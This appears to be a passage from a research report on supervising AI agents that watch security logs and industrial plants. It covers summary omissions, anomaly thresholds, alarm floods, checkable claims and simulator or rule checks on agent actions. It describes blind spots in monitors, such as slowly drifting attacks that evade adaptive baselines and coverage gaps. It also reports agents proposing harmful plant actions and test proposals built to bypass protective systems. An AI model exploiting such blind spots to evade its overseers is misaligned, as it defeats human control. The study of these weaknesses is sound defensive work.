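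So summarizing can help when the full data would overwhelm the reader, at least when the reader is a language model. But the best model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents. It and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The summarizer also received the exact question that the investigator was trying to answer. Writers of daily reports rarely have that advantage, since a supervisor often reads a summary to find out what to ask.

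### Facts that disappear before the writing starts

Improving the model that writes a summary cannot restore facts missing from its input. Cadet and colleagues built a system that gives a language model selected results from prepared log queries. They compared its answers with experts' published solutions to 17 malware cases, which let them trace where the missing facts were lost.

In one case, the attacker used at least eleven addresses to control infected machines. The search software returned only the ten highest-ranked entries, so it dropped the eleventh address before the model began to write. No change to the writing instructions could have recovered it. A supervisor would have had little reason to suspect a gap, because a list of ten addresses looks complete. Raising the limit fixed the problem, but a system could also show how many entries it found and how many it passed on.

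Other facts got lost in the next step. The system divides the query results into chunks and, for each question, selects the chunks closest to it in meaning. Claude Sonnet 4 found 39% of the expected answers with one chunk per question, 72% with three, 86% with five and 94% with seven. In one case, using seven chunks instead of three raised its recall from 50% to 100%. In another case, which involved three infected machines, the system cut off the prompt at 20,000 characters. Raising the limit to 60,000 increased recall from 27% to 98%.

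More material did not always help. Claude did no better with fourteen chunks than with seven, and GPT-4o fell from 69% to 64%. Results were much worse without the selection step. The researchers took a case with 3,694 log records and gave each model as many as would fit, starting with the earliest. That was 158 records (4.3%) for Claude and 22 (0.6%) for the GPT models. These early records mostly showed a computer starting up normally. Every model identified the infected machine but missed the attacker's domains and servers, which appeared only later in the logs.

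The form of the request matters too. Cadet and colleagues first asked models for a narrative of an attack on a company's Windows accounts. They then asked for a list of each step with its time, which raised the recall of the two best models to 96%. A missing step may be easier to notice in a timed list than in a narrative, which can sound coherent without it.

Scoring by recall alone can also reward the wrong behaviour. When Claude had only one chunk, it often answered "Not found", while the GPT models answered from whatever they had. The GPT models scored slightly higher on average, 44% to 46% against Claude's 39%. But "Not found" may be more useful to a supervisor, because it at least shows that something is missing.

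### Asking questions instead of reading a summary

A supervisor could instead question an AI assistant that has access to the data. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, tested this with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. About half used an assistant built on GPT-4o, and the others used a dashboard of charts and filters. Both tools used the same year of invented factory data, including machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. The participants did three tasks of increasing difficulty, starting with a search for the day of lowest consumption.

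| Task | Accuracy with assistant | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with assistant | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.93 | 0.86 | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 0.87 | 0.83 | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 0.47 | 0.50 | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Accuracy over all three tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.756 with the assistant and 0.730 with the dashboard, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant's users were clearly faster only on the easiest task. They also reported less mental effort, though this advantage shrank as the tasks became harder. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain part of that change.

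The assistant made the work feel easier but did not reliably improve decisions. On the hardest task, participants had to combine many pieces of information. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard helps with such a task because everything stays visible at once, while in a conversation people get facts one answer at a time. They recommend combining the two so that people can ask questions and inspect the evidence.

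A dashboard also leaves things out, but its designer decides in advance what to omit. It shows the same charts every day, so people can easily notice when one is missing. An assistant's omissions depend on the questions people ask it. A supervisor who asks only about attacks on the mail server may learn nothing about the payroll server.

### The raters had the originals

All the measurements of summary quality described here required something to compare the summary with. Anthropic's raters had the original interactions, Google's analysts had the tickets, and Cadet and colleagues had experts' solutions. A supervisor of an agent that reads telemetry has only the summary. The supervisor may learn from a 98% completeness rating how often such summaries are good enough, but not whether a particular summary is.

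The rating can still be useful. A nurse can rely on a thermometer without checking it against a laboratory standard before every reading, because someone has already tested it. Similarly, a supervisor can rely on a tested summarizer if the new data resemble the test data and the summarizer has not changed.

Telemetry does not much resemble the data in these tests. In a Google ticket, a person has already selected what matters. In one example from Kramer and colleagues, the investigation fits into six short comments. The median analyst needed less than three and a half minutes to review an incident and compare its two summaries. No one could judge the completeness of a summary of a day's network logs that way. Researchers can test for omissions most easily when a person can read the source, but those are the cases where a supervisor least needs a summary.

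Attackers can also choose what goes into the logs, so a summarizer that works well on ordinary activity may do worse when someone is trying to mislead it. Anthropic keeps its exact summarizing prompt secret to reduce this risk.

A company can learn something about what summaries omit by staging an attack, because it then knows what the summary should contain. Anthropic's raters included such tests, and the Windows attack that Cadet and colleagues studied came from a similar exercise. The results apply best to attacks like the staged one, so they are of little help with attacks that nobody thought to stage.

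Experienced readers can also spot some omissions from the text alone. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) draws up a checklist for security reports from 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners, and presents an AI evaluator that scores reports against it. The criteria include a clear conclusion, specific next steps and a description of the effect on the business. Because the evaluator's only input is the report, it can detect that the report never discusses the business, but not that the attacker used an eleventh address.

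Defenders of summaries can reply that the supervisor does not need to read everything. The supervisor can follow citations to the evidence behind particular statements, and random spot checks cover some of the data that the summary does not cite. Anthropic's reviewers used both, and Sumers and colleagues found that the usage summaries were highly reliable indicators of what users were doing.

Citations help reviewers catch errors much more than omissions. If a usage summary states that a customer is running a click farm, a reviewer can open the cited interactions and check whether that is true. But a summary contains no citation for something it leaves out. The summarizer also chooses which interactions to cite as representative, and might choose ones that fit its conclusion.

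Random checks avoid that problem because the summarizer doesn't choose what the person reads. They work well for common behaviour. If a tenth of a customer's interactions belong to a click farm, a sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. They work badly for rare events, such as the two missed attacks among the invented company's 9,882 dismissed alerts. Anthropic's reviewers also drew their samples from users whose summaries already looked suspicious, so they could not find harmful users whose summaries looked innocent.

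Both methods also assume that the person can understand the original. People can usually understand a conversation with a chatbot, but not a network packet. Systems can avoid this problem by citing something more readable than the raw data. Cadet and colleagues, for example, require the model to name the files that support each answer, and most of these files contain query results that condense many events into a short list. In the case of the missing address, a supervisor who opened the cited file would have found the same ten addresses.

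## Anomaly flags and alarms

An anomaly flag, unlike a summary, directs the supervisor to particular cases. Software that raises flags needs a *baseline* that describes normal behaviour, a *score* that measures how far each new observation departs from the baseline, and a *threshold* above which a score triggers a flag.

Suppose that a machine at the invented company contacts 40 outside addresses in a typical hour, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 10. One night it contacts 250 in an hour. A common score is the distance from the average, counted in standard deviations:

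score = (250 − 40) / 10 = 21

With a threshold of 3, any hour with more than 70 addresses raises a flag.

The score measures how unusual the hour was, not how harmful it was. A high score may only mean that the machine was running a new backup program. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password at ten in the morning and opens the files its owner opens every day may score close to zero. Anomaly detection works only to the extent that harmful behaviour is also unusual.

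In industrial plants, "alarm" has a narrower meaning. The International Society of Automation writes the main American standard for plant alarms. Its *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Engineers often set the threshold from what they know about the equipment, such as the pressure a tank can withstand, rather than from past readings. A very unusual pressure may therefore need no alarm.

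### Baselines and thresholds

The software learns a baseline by collecting a history of some measurement, perhaps over 30 days, and calculating the average and the spread. It may calculate these separately for each machine, or for nights and weekdays. More elaborate systems train a model to predict the next event and use the size of its error as the score, but they still need a threshold.

A threshold of 3 standard deviations above the mean sounds strict, but it can produce many flags. If hourly counts followed a bell curve, a normal hour would exceed it only 0.135% of the time. A company with 10,000 machines records 240,000 machine-hours a day, so it would get about 324 flags a day without any attack. Real network traffic has more extreme values than a bell curve, so the true number would probably be higher.

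Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The table gives four threshold settings for the invented security agent, calculated on the assumption that the scores of harmless alerts and of real attacks each follow a bell curve with the same spread. The second row is the agent's performance in the original example.

| Share of harmless alerts flagged | False flags | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Precision |
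|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 1% | 100 | 18 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 14 | 6 | 58% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9 | 11 | 90% |

The best setting depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. The 1% setting is the best of the four if a missed attack is 50 times as bad, but the 5% setting is better if it is 1,000 times as bad. A company that doesn't know how many attacks it misses can't fill in the last three columns, so it may choose a threshold mainly by how many flags its staff will tolerate.

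Baselines also go out of date. ISA notes that a good alarm system can deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change. Suppose the company moves its email to an outside provider, and its machines now contact 80 addresses in an ordinary hour. Under the old baseline, each of these hours gets a score of 4, so the software flags them all. Statisticians call this kind of change *drift*. The usual remedy is to keep relearning the baseline from recent data.

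A baseline that is continually updated can also adapt to an attack. Suppose an attacker copies data out of the network and raises a machine's outgoing traffic by 1% a day. The software compares each day's traffic with the average of the previous 30 days and raises a flag if it is more than 30% higher. Each day's traffic is only about 16% above that average, so the software never raises a flag, although after a year the traffic is 38 times what it was. A fixed baseline would have flagged the traffic on the 27th day, but it would also have flagged the harmless move to a new email provider.

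The company could keep both baselines and compare them. Someone would then have to decide whether each difference came from drift or from an attack, which requires the kind of investigation the flags were meant to avoid. Neither baseline helps if the attacker was already in the network during the learning period, because the software then treats the attack as normal.

Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing alert filters on data from a later period than the training data, and reporting how performance declines over time. Mixing data from the two periods hides the effect of drift.

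### Why most flags are false

Suppose the company buys a better detector, which flags 99% of attacks and only 1% of harmless alerts. On an average day it flags about 20 of the 20 attacks (19.8, to be exact) and about 100 of the 9,980 harmless alerts. Precision is therefore about 17%:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

= (0.99 × 0.002) / (0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998) ≈ 0.17

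The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of expecting 99% of a detector's flags to be right because the detector is right 99% of the time. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising it and consider it still a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms improves a detector's precision far more than catching more attacks does. Catching every attack would raise precision only from 16.6% to 16.7%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 66%.

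The Illinois supercomputing centre is a harder case, because only about 0.01% of its daily alerts came from true attacks. At that base rate, the same detector would have a precision of about 1%. For half its flags to be real, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. The centre's own detection rules raise the alerts, so about 0.01% is also the combined precision of those rules.

That figure comes from one organisation. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed research on AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset of their 87 core studies had evidence from production or field use. Most used public benchmarks or simulations, which often contain a much higher share of attacks than a real network does. There is not enough evidence to give a typical precision for security flags.

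A detector with 17% precision can still be useful. One in 500 of all alerts is real, compared with about one in six of the flagged alerts. Checking 120 flags at ten minutes each takes 20 hours, or two and a half shifts, while checking all 10,000 alerts would take more than 200 shifts. Running a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged alerts could leave about 20 attacks and one false alarm, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. They seldom would be, because both would tend to flag the same harmless but unusual activity, such as a new backup program.

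False alarms also change how people work. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face a steady stream of them begin to suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. A skilled attacker can exploit the resulting blind spots. An analyst who opens only "critical" alerts has in effect raised the alarm threshold, without anyone calculating how many attacks the higher threshold will miss.

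### Milford Haven, 1994

Control room operators faced this problem before security teams did. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and lightning started a fire. That morning, staff shut down all the Pembroke Cracking Company's units there except the one that broke heavy oil into lighter products.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes what happened next in its investigation report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system indicated that it was open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure-relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas.

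The flare system could not handle so much liquid. About five hours after the storm began to disrupt the plant, an outlet pipe failed on the drum that separates liquid from gas before the flare. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded. The explosion had disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn. They lasted until Tuesday evening.

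Alarms had been coming in throughout those five hours. HSE's investigators found that the two operators received 275 of them in the last eleven minutes. That is about one every two and a half seconds, too fast for anyone to read each alarm, work out its cause and act on it.

Fewer alarms would not have corrected the valve reading. But HSE also found that the control panel's graphics gave no overview of the process. An operator who could see on one screen that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it would have had reason to doubt the valve's indicator. Operators needed to compare two readings, which is hard to do from a list of separate alarms.

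Besides the alarms and displays, HSE blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

### Giving every alarm a response

Digital control systems had made such floods more likely. Slaugenhaupt's *From managing to optimizing alarms* explains that each new alarm on the old panel boards took effort and money, so engineers needed a good reason to add one. Computers made it easy to put an alarm on everything. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes a count of 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift at an Esso plant, or about 12 a minute.

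HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* sets out the principle that every alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response. The alarm threshold should leave the operator enough time to respond before the situation gets worse. A condition the operator can do nothing about shouldn't trigger an alarm, though it may belong in a log or a message to the maintenance team.

Engineers apply this principle through *alarm rationalisation*. A team reviews each possible alarm and records its threshold, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how urgent it is. The team drops alarms that don't meet the principle. Because a full review takes a lot of work, a team at an existing plant may start with the few alarms that repeat most often.

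IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from the main standards for large plants with a central control room:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
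| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | under 5 | more than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. In the last minutes at Milford Haven, alarms arrived at about 25 times the rate that marks the start of a flood. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because a "high" label doesn't help an operator choose between alarms if most of them have it.

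An average of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading start to recover. That argument is sensible, but there is little evidence for the exact figures. Chemical Engineering magazine reports that the standards treat 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over a long period, and that more research on how operators perform is needed to validate the targets. The targets also come from the 2016 American standard and the third edition of EEMUA 191, an industry guide. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), is more recent. A fourth edition of EEMUA 191 came out in 2024, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

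Slaugenhaupt argues against treating a low number of alarms as the goal. A modern pressure sensor can report that its electronics are failing, and that warning may arrive early enough to prevent an upset. Removing it would lower the alarm count but make the plant less safe. It is better to show such alarms only when they matter. For example, if a compressor fails, a dozen devices that depend on its air supply may each raise an alarm. Once the operator knows about the compressor, the system can hold back their alarms. But engineers have to write rules for this in advance, and the rules only work if sensors can detect the situation.

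The hypothetical security agent raises 118 flags a day, or about one every 12 minutes. That meets the average target of one every ten minutes for a single console if someone is always on duty, but a person working one eight-hour shift could handle only 48 flags at the target rate. The flags may also arrive in bursts, since one faulty software update can make hundreds of machines look odd at once.

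The rule that every alarm should have a defined response is harder to apply to anomaly flags. An operator who gets a low-pressure alarm on a tank can open the nitrogen valve. The only response to a flag that a machine is behaving unusually is to investigate, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take. Flags about the agent's own actions are easier to plan for. If the agent disconnects more than five machines in an hour, for instance, the supervisor could pause it and call the network team. The company can write that instruction in advance, and the supervisor can follow it without understanding the network data.

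### A test with 92 operators

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested the effects of adding different kinds of support. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and divided them into four groups of 23. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had rationalised alarms. The third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had AI support as well.

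*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that detected faults early, told operators about the possible consequences and gave them a shortened procedure that changed with the situation. The AI combined reinforcement learning with a probabilistic model that experts helped to build, and was not a language model.

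Each participant faced three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor. While dealing with a flood of alarms, the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes a field worker needed to fix the fault.

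The researchers analysed data from 87 participants and compared each group with the one before it:

- **Rationalised alarms** made little difference in the two easier scenarios. In the flood, the second group made fewer errors than the first (p = 0.034, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the groups did not really differ).
- **On-screen procedures** led to faster responses in the easiest scenario and more consistent performance in the middle one, but did not clearly change the error rate in any of the three.
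- **AI support** helped a good deal in the two easier scenarios. Operators reacted sooner, and the plant recovered faster and raised fewer alarms. In the flood, the fourth group acknowledged more alarms than the third but did not clearly do better on anything else.

The AI therefore helped least when there was most to deal with. In their analysis of 47 participants, Abbas and colleagues reported that AI support reduced perceived workload and improved situational awareness. Both benefits are worth having, but a lower perceived workload doesn't by itself prevent a reactor from overheating.

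The result for rationalised alarms is encouraging but not strong. The comparison between the first two groups involved 31 statistical tests, of which one or two would probably fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Seven did, so there is probably some real effect, though the difference in errors alone could be luck. The simulator logged about the same number of alarms for both groups during the alarm flood, so the benefit may have come more from showing operators which alarms mattered than from having fewer things go wrong.

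Amazu and colleagues then fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood, and the models ranked the groups differently:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Rationalised alarms | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Rationalised alarms, on-screen procedures | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| All of these and AI support | 0.31 | 0.45 |

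The AI group did worse than the people with rationalised alarms and paper according to the first model, but did best according to the second. This is probably partly because the logistic regression gives the groups a single coefficient, as if each added form of support had the same effect in every scenario, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise. It cannot easily represent support that helps with simple faults but gets in the way during a flood of alarms.

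The Bayesian network is less restrictive, but its estimates come from about 22 people per group, so the gap between 0.36 and 0.31 is about one participant. The direct comparison also found no clear difference in errors between the third and fourth groups (p = 0.176). The experiment therefore shows that AI support produced no measurable improvement when operators most needed one, but not that it made a flood more dangerous. Professional operators, who know their plant and have practised its emergencies, might also have done better than students with any of the four kinds of support.

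In the Bayesian network, the number of alarms was the best predictor of an error, ahead of the scenario. A supervisor could therefore use a rising alarm count as a sign that someone needs help. The result does not prove that alarms cause errors, since an operator who makes a mistake also sets off more alarms.

### When nothing is flagged

With the better detector, about 9,880 alerts a day go unflagged, and on average 0.2 of them are real attacks. Each unflagged alert has about a one in 50,000 chance of being a real attack, so the supervisor can reasonably leave it alone.

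This detector normally raises about 100 false flags a day, so a day with no flags almost certainly means that it has stopped working or that data has stopped reaching it. At the strictest setting in the threshold table, it raises only one false flag a day on average. A day without attacks would then produce no flags 37% of the time, and the supervisor could easily mistake a broken detector for a quiet day.

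A flag can also be missing because someone turned it off. Slaugenhaupt lists three forms of suppression in the American standard. An operator can "shelve" an alarm for a while, the system can hold it back under conditions that engineers chose in advance, or staff can take it out of service during maintenance. All three have good uses, but on the screen a suppressed alarm looks the same as one that has no reason to sound. In security work, a flag may also be missing because the agent dismissed the alert or because no rule covered the activity.

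A supervisor can distinguish between some of these explanations if an empty list also shows when each data source last reported, which alarms are suppressed, who suppressed them and when they will return. The company can also plant test attacks and count how many the detector flags. If it flags all 30 of them, its recall for attacks of that kind is probably above 90%, because a detector with a recall of exactly 90% would flag all 30 only about 4% of the time.

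These checks depend on accurate readings, which an attacker may falsify. Readings can also be wrong without an attack, as at Milford Haven, where the control system showed a shut valve as open. The valve's displayed position therefore gave the operators no reason for concern.

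## Turning the agent's conclusions into claims that can be checked

At Milford Haven, comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it would have exposed the false valve reading. A checkable claim allows the same kind of comparison because it comes with a test that does not rely on the agent's own report.

Suppose a security agent dismisses an alert about a large overnight upload because "the traffic is consistent with a routine backup". This explanation may well be right, but it doesn't give people a way to test it. The agent could instead claim that the company's schedule lists a backup at that hour, and that all the data went to the backup provider's address. A program can check whether each claim is true in seconds.

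A system can use both a prose explanation and a category that can be checked, as long as it keeps them apart. In *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026), a language model explains the condition of a piece of equipment in prose and assigns it a category. Fixed rules work out the category separately, and the system compares the two results. A wrong category shows up as a mismatch, but nobody has tested the prose.

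Someone also has to confirm that the procedure tests the statement. A supervisor who cannot read database queries might accept a query that searches the wrong machine. But an engineer can check a query once, and the company can then run it thousands of times.

### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a query that searches or counts records in a log. Physical plants offer another, because matter and energy do not disappear. In the simulated chemical plant that Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) describe in *OperAItor*, 100 kilomoles of isopropanol enter a reactor every hour (a kilomole is a fixed number of molecules), and 70% of it turns into acetone. A distillation column then splits the liquid into a stream of 73.2 kilomoles an hour that is 94.2% acetone and one of 26.8 that is 4.0% acetone. If nothing is leaking, the acetone leaving should match the 70 kilomoles produced:

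73.2 × 0.942 + 26.8 × 0.040 = 70.0

If the instruments gave a total of 60, the claim that the plant was running normally would be false. People could not tell from the balance whether acetone was leaking, the reaction had slowed, or a meter was wrong. While tank levels are changing, the calculation must also include the liquid that the tanks gain or lose.

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about time. It adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic, and engineers can attach time limits to them. A company might require the agent to notify the network team within 15 minutes of disconnecting any machine:

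G (disconnect → F[0, 15 min] notice)

A program can test this rule against a log of the agent's actions. The rule needs a time limit because nobody can ever prove "the team will eventually get a notice" false. Vyas and Mercangöz use a similar rule in their plant, though not in this notation. An action counts as a full recovery only if the faulty readings return to acceptable values within a 30-minute simulation and stay there for at least two minutes.

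Checking an agent's prediction calls for a simulator. If an agent claims that cutting the feed will keep a column below its pressure limit, engineers can try the change on a digital twin, a running model of the plant, before making it in the real plant. The result is reliable only if the model represents the plant accurately.

People can check some claims against engineering drawings. A piping and instrumentation diagram shows a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments and how they connect. If an agent proposes to open a valve that is not on the diagram, a reviewer can reject the proposal without running a simulation.

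### "This machine is not compromised"

Suppose the security agent dismisses an alert about PAY-07, the payroll server, and reports that the machine is not compromised. No query can test that conclusion directly, because the logs don't record whether a machine is compromised. But break-ins tend to leave traces, and the agent can make a separate claim about each kind of trace. The queries below cover 3 March 2026, and each claim holds if its query returns a count of zero.

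```
-- 1. PAY-07 contacted no address on the list of known attack servers.
SELECT count(*) FROM connections
WHERE host = 'PAY-07' AND day = '2026-03-03'
  AND destination IN (SELECT address FROM known_bad);

-- 2. Every account that logged in had also done so in the previous 90 days.
SELECT count(*) FROM logins
WHERE host = 'PAY-07' AND day = '2026-03-03'
  AND account NOT IN (SELECT account FROM logins
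    WHERE host = 'PAY-07'
      AND day BETWEEN '2025-12-03' AND '2026-03-02');

-- 3. PAY-07 ran no program that is missing from the approved list.
SELECT count(*) FROM programs_started
WHERE host = 'PAY-07' AND day = '2026-03-03'
  AND fingerprint NOT IN (SELECT fingerprint FROM approved);

-- 4. Nobody added an account, a service or a scheduled task.
SELECT count(*) FROM changes
WHERE host = 'PAY-07' AND day = '2026-03-03'
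  AND kind IN ('new account', 'new service', 'new task');
```

Software separate from the agent runs the queries. The supervisor only has to read four counts, and can ask an analyst to look at the connection records behind any count above zero.

Suppose an attacker has stolen the password of a payroll clerk who uses the server every day. The attacker logs in as the clerk, opens the salary files in an approved program and uploads them to a popular file-sharing site. All four counts are zero. The agent could add a claim about how much data left the server, or compare the clerk's logins with the building's door records. Each new claim rules out another kind of attack, but together they never establish that the server is "not compromised", which means that nobody is using it without permission. Logs record which account did something, but not who was typing or whether that person had permission,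 so this part of the conclusion can't be fully turned into claims that people can check.

The queries have other gaps. The first can find only attack servers that someone has already reported. The fourth misses an account that an attacker added in February. Searching further back helps, but only as far back as the stored logs go.

The agent's evidence supports only a narrower statement, which is that on 3 March the logs contained no sign of four named kinds of activity on PAY-07. The supervisor should get this statement, even though it is less reassuring than the original.

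### Why absence needs a claim about coverage

A count of zero may mean that nothing happened, or it may mean that the logging program crashed, the records went to a different database or someone mistyped the search term as "PAY-7". A claim that something happened is easier to establish, since one genuine record is enough. A claim that nothing happened depends on the whole search, so it needs a second claim about *coverage*, meaning how much of the relevant data the search reached.

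If the logging program on PAY-07 sends a signal every minute to show that it is running, the coverage query is short:

```
SELECT count(DISTINCT minute) FROM heartbeats
WHERE host = 'PAY-07' AND day = '2026-03-03';
```

A full day gives 1,440 minutes. If the result is 1,310, the four zeros cover only 91% of the day. An attacker who switched off the logging would have worked during the missing 130 minutes, so 91% coverage does not make the supervisor 91% safe.

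The signal proves that the program was running, but not that it recorded the right things. To test this, the company can start a harmless unapproved program on PAY-07 and see whether the third count rises from zero to one. Even this test is reliable only if nobody alters the records afterwards.

Some gaps in what an agent can observe are permanent. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services security agent that relied on CloudTrail, a log of requests to Amazon's cloud. CloudTrail can show that someone started a virtual machine, but not which programs ran inside it, so searching it for malicious programs would find nothing whether or not the machine was infected.

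An agent's tools can record coverage automatically. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), the researchers log how many queries their experimental agent planned, how many ran without an error and how many returned any rows. For text files, they log separately whether the search had any files to read and whether it found a match. A supervisor can use this record to distinguish an empty result from a search that never ran. However, the system returns at most five rows per query, so a list of the busiest addresses could leave out the sixth, much as Cadet and colleagues' system dropped an eleventh address.

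### Testing proposed actions in simulated plants

Industrial researchers have mostly tested claims about what an agent proposes to do. Vyas and Mercangöz gave their simulated acetone plant 22 alarms and 11 interlocks, which shut equipment down at dangerous readings and which the agent could not override. They prepared 20 scenarios with one or more faults, such as failed pumps, a leaking drum and a blocked hydrogen vent. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of them.

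When monitoring software detected a fault, a language model proposed up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump. The researchers compared five ways of deciding whether to carry them out:

- **No check**, except that the plant could accept the commands.
- **Model judge**: a second call to the same language model reviewed the proposal.
- **Simulator**: a digital twin ran each proposal forward 30 minutes and compared it with doing nothing.
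- **Rules**: software checked a structured record of the proposal, using a framework that Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) set out in *ADMITBench*. The evidence cited had to exist in the plant's own measurements, and the agent needed the authority to act and had to follow the required procedure. The model's own diagnosis did not count as evidence.
- **Rules and simulator**: the proposal had to pass the rules and a 30-minute simulation.

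The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended with the plant stopping. In the first column, the agent could decide again every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other columns, it decided once and could decide again only after a new urgent alarm or pump failure.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
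| Model judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulator | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulator | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Each scenario ran only once per combination, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The simulator clearly did better than the model judge only when GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions (5 stops against 11), possibly because an agent that intervenes often has more chances to do damage. For Qwen and Mistral, the choice of check hardly mattered. All four models are small and well behind the best now available, and a stronger model might make a better judge.

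In one scenario, a drum was leaking, and an agent whose proposals were not checked in a simulator lowered the drum's target level, which made the controllers draw out even more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, but would have lasted about 46 without the agent. With simulator checks, less liquid entered the plant and less was drawn from the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended. In extra trials, models that had the relevant information about the drum still often proposed drawing more liquid from it, so explaining the plant to a model did not replace testing its proposals.

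The rules worked best for Llama, the smallest model, cutting the number of stops from 13 to 7. This may be more because filling in the record prompted Llama to act than because the rules rejected bad proposals. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing when there was no check, but started the standby pump within two and a half minutes when it had to fill in the record. In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz submitted deliberately improper proposals, and the rules blocked them in 12 of 20 cases, including all four attempts to bypass a protective system.

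These results probably overstate how well the simulator would work in practice, because it copied the plant perfectly, including the hidden fault, and no real digital twin does that. The researchers also stopped the plant's clock while the agent and the checks were running. With the simulator, an average decision took 118 seconds for GPT-5 nano and 405 seconds for Mistral running on the researchers' own hardware. The plant stopped about seven minutes after the failure of the pump that returns liquid to the column, and in a separate test the monitoring software needed two minutes to confirm that fault. If Mistral had then taken its average time, its decision would have come after the plant had stopped.

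In four scenarios the column lost its cooling, and a search found no permitted single action that kept the plant within its limits. The right response was to call for help. A checking system therefore has to accept "escalate" as a valid proposal, as the rules here did. Otherwise it will push an agent towards the least bad intervention.

### When a check rejects every proposal

Rejecting an agent's bad actions does not guarantee that it will find a good one. In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), agents proposed recovery actions, a simulator tested them, and a check using fixed rules either approved each action or returned it with the reason for rejection. The paper extends *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025), which used the same kind of loop to handle a clogged pipe.

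The first test plant was a simulated mixing unit with four tanks, where the agent switches pumps and valves on or off. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. All nine failures involved a weakened pump or a faulty sensor. GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve it needed, but with the weakened pump it often switched on the main pump as well, which the plan did not allow. Among the runs that needed correction, feedback from the checks corrected only 44% of those with the weakened pump and 33% of those with the faulty sensor.

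The second plant was a simulated stirred reactor, where the agent adjusts target values for temperature, liquid level and flow. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. GPT-4o-mini did worst when a cooling valve was stuck almost closed, succeeding in 4 of 10 runs. In the other six, it kept submitting unsuitable values until it reached the limit on attempts. GPT-4.1-mini also needed about two corrections per run with this fault, but succeeded every time.

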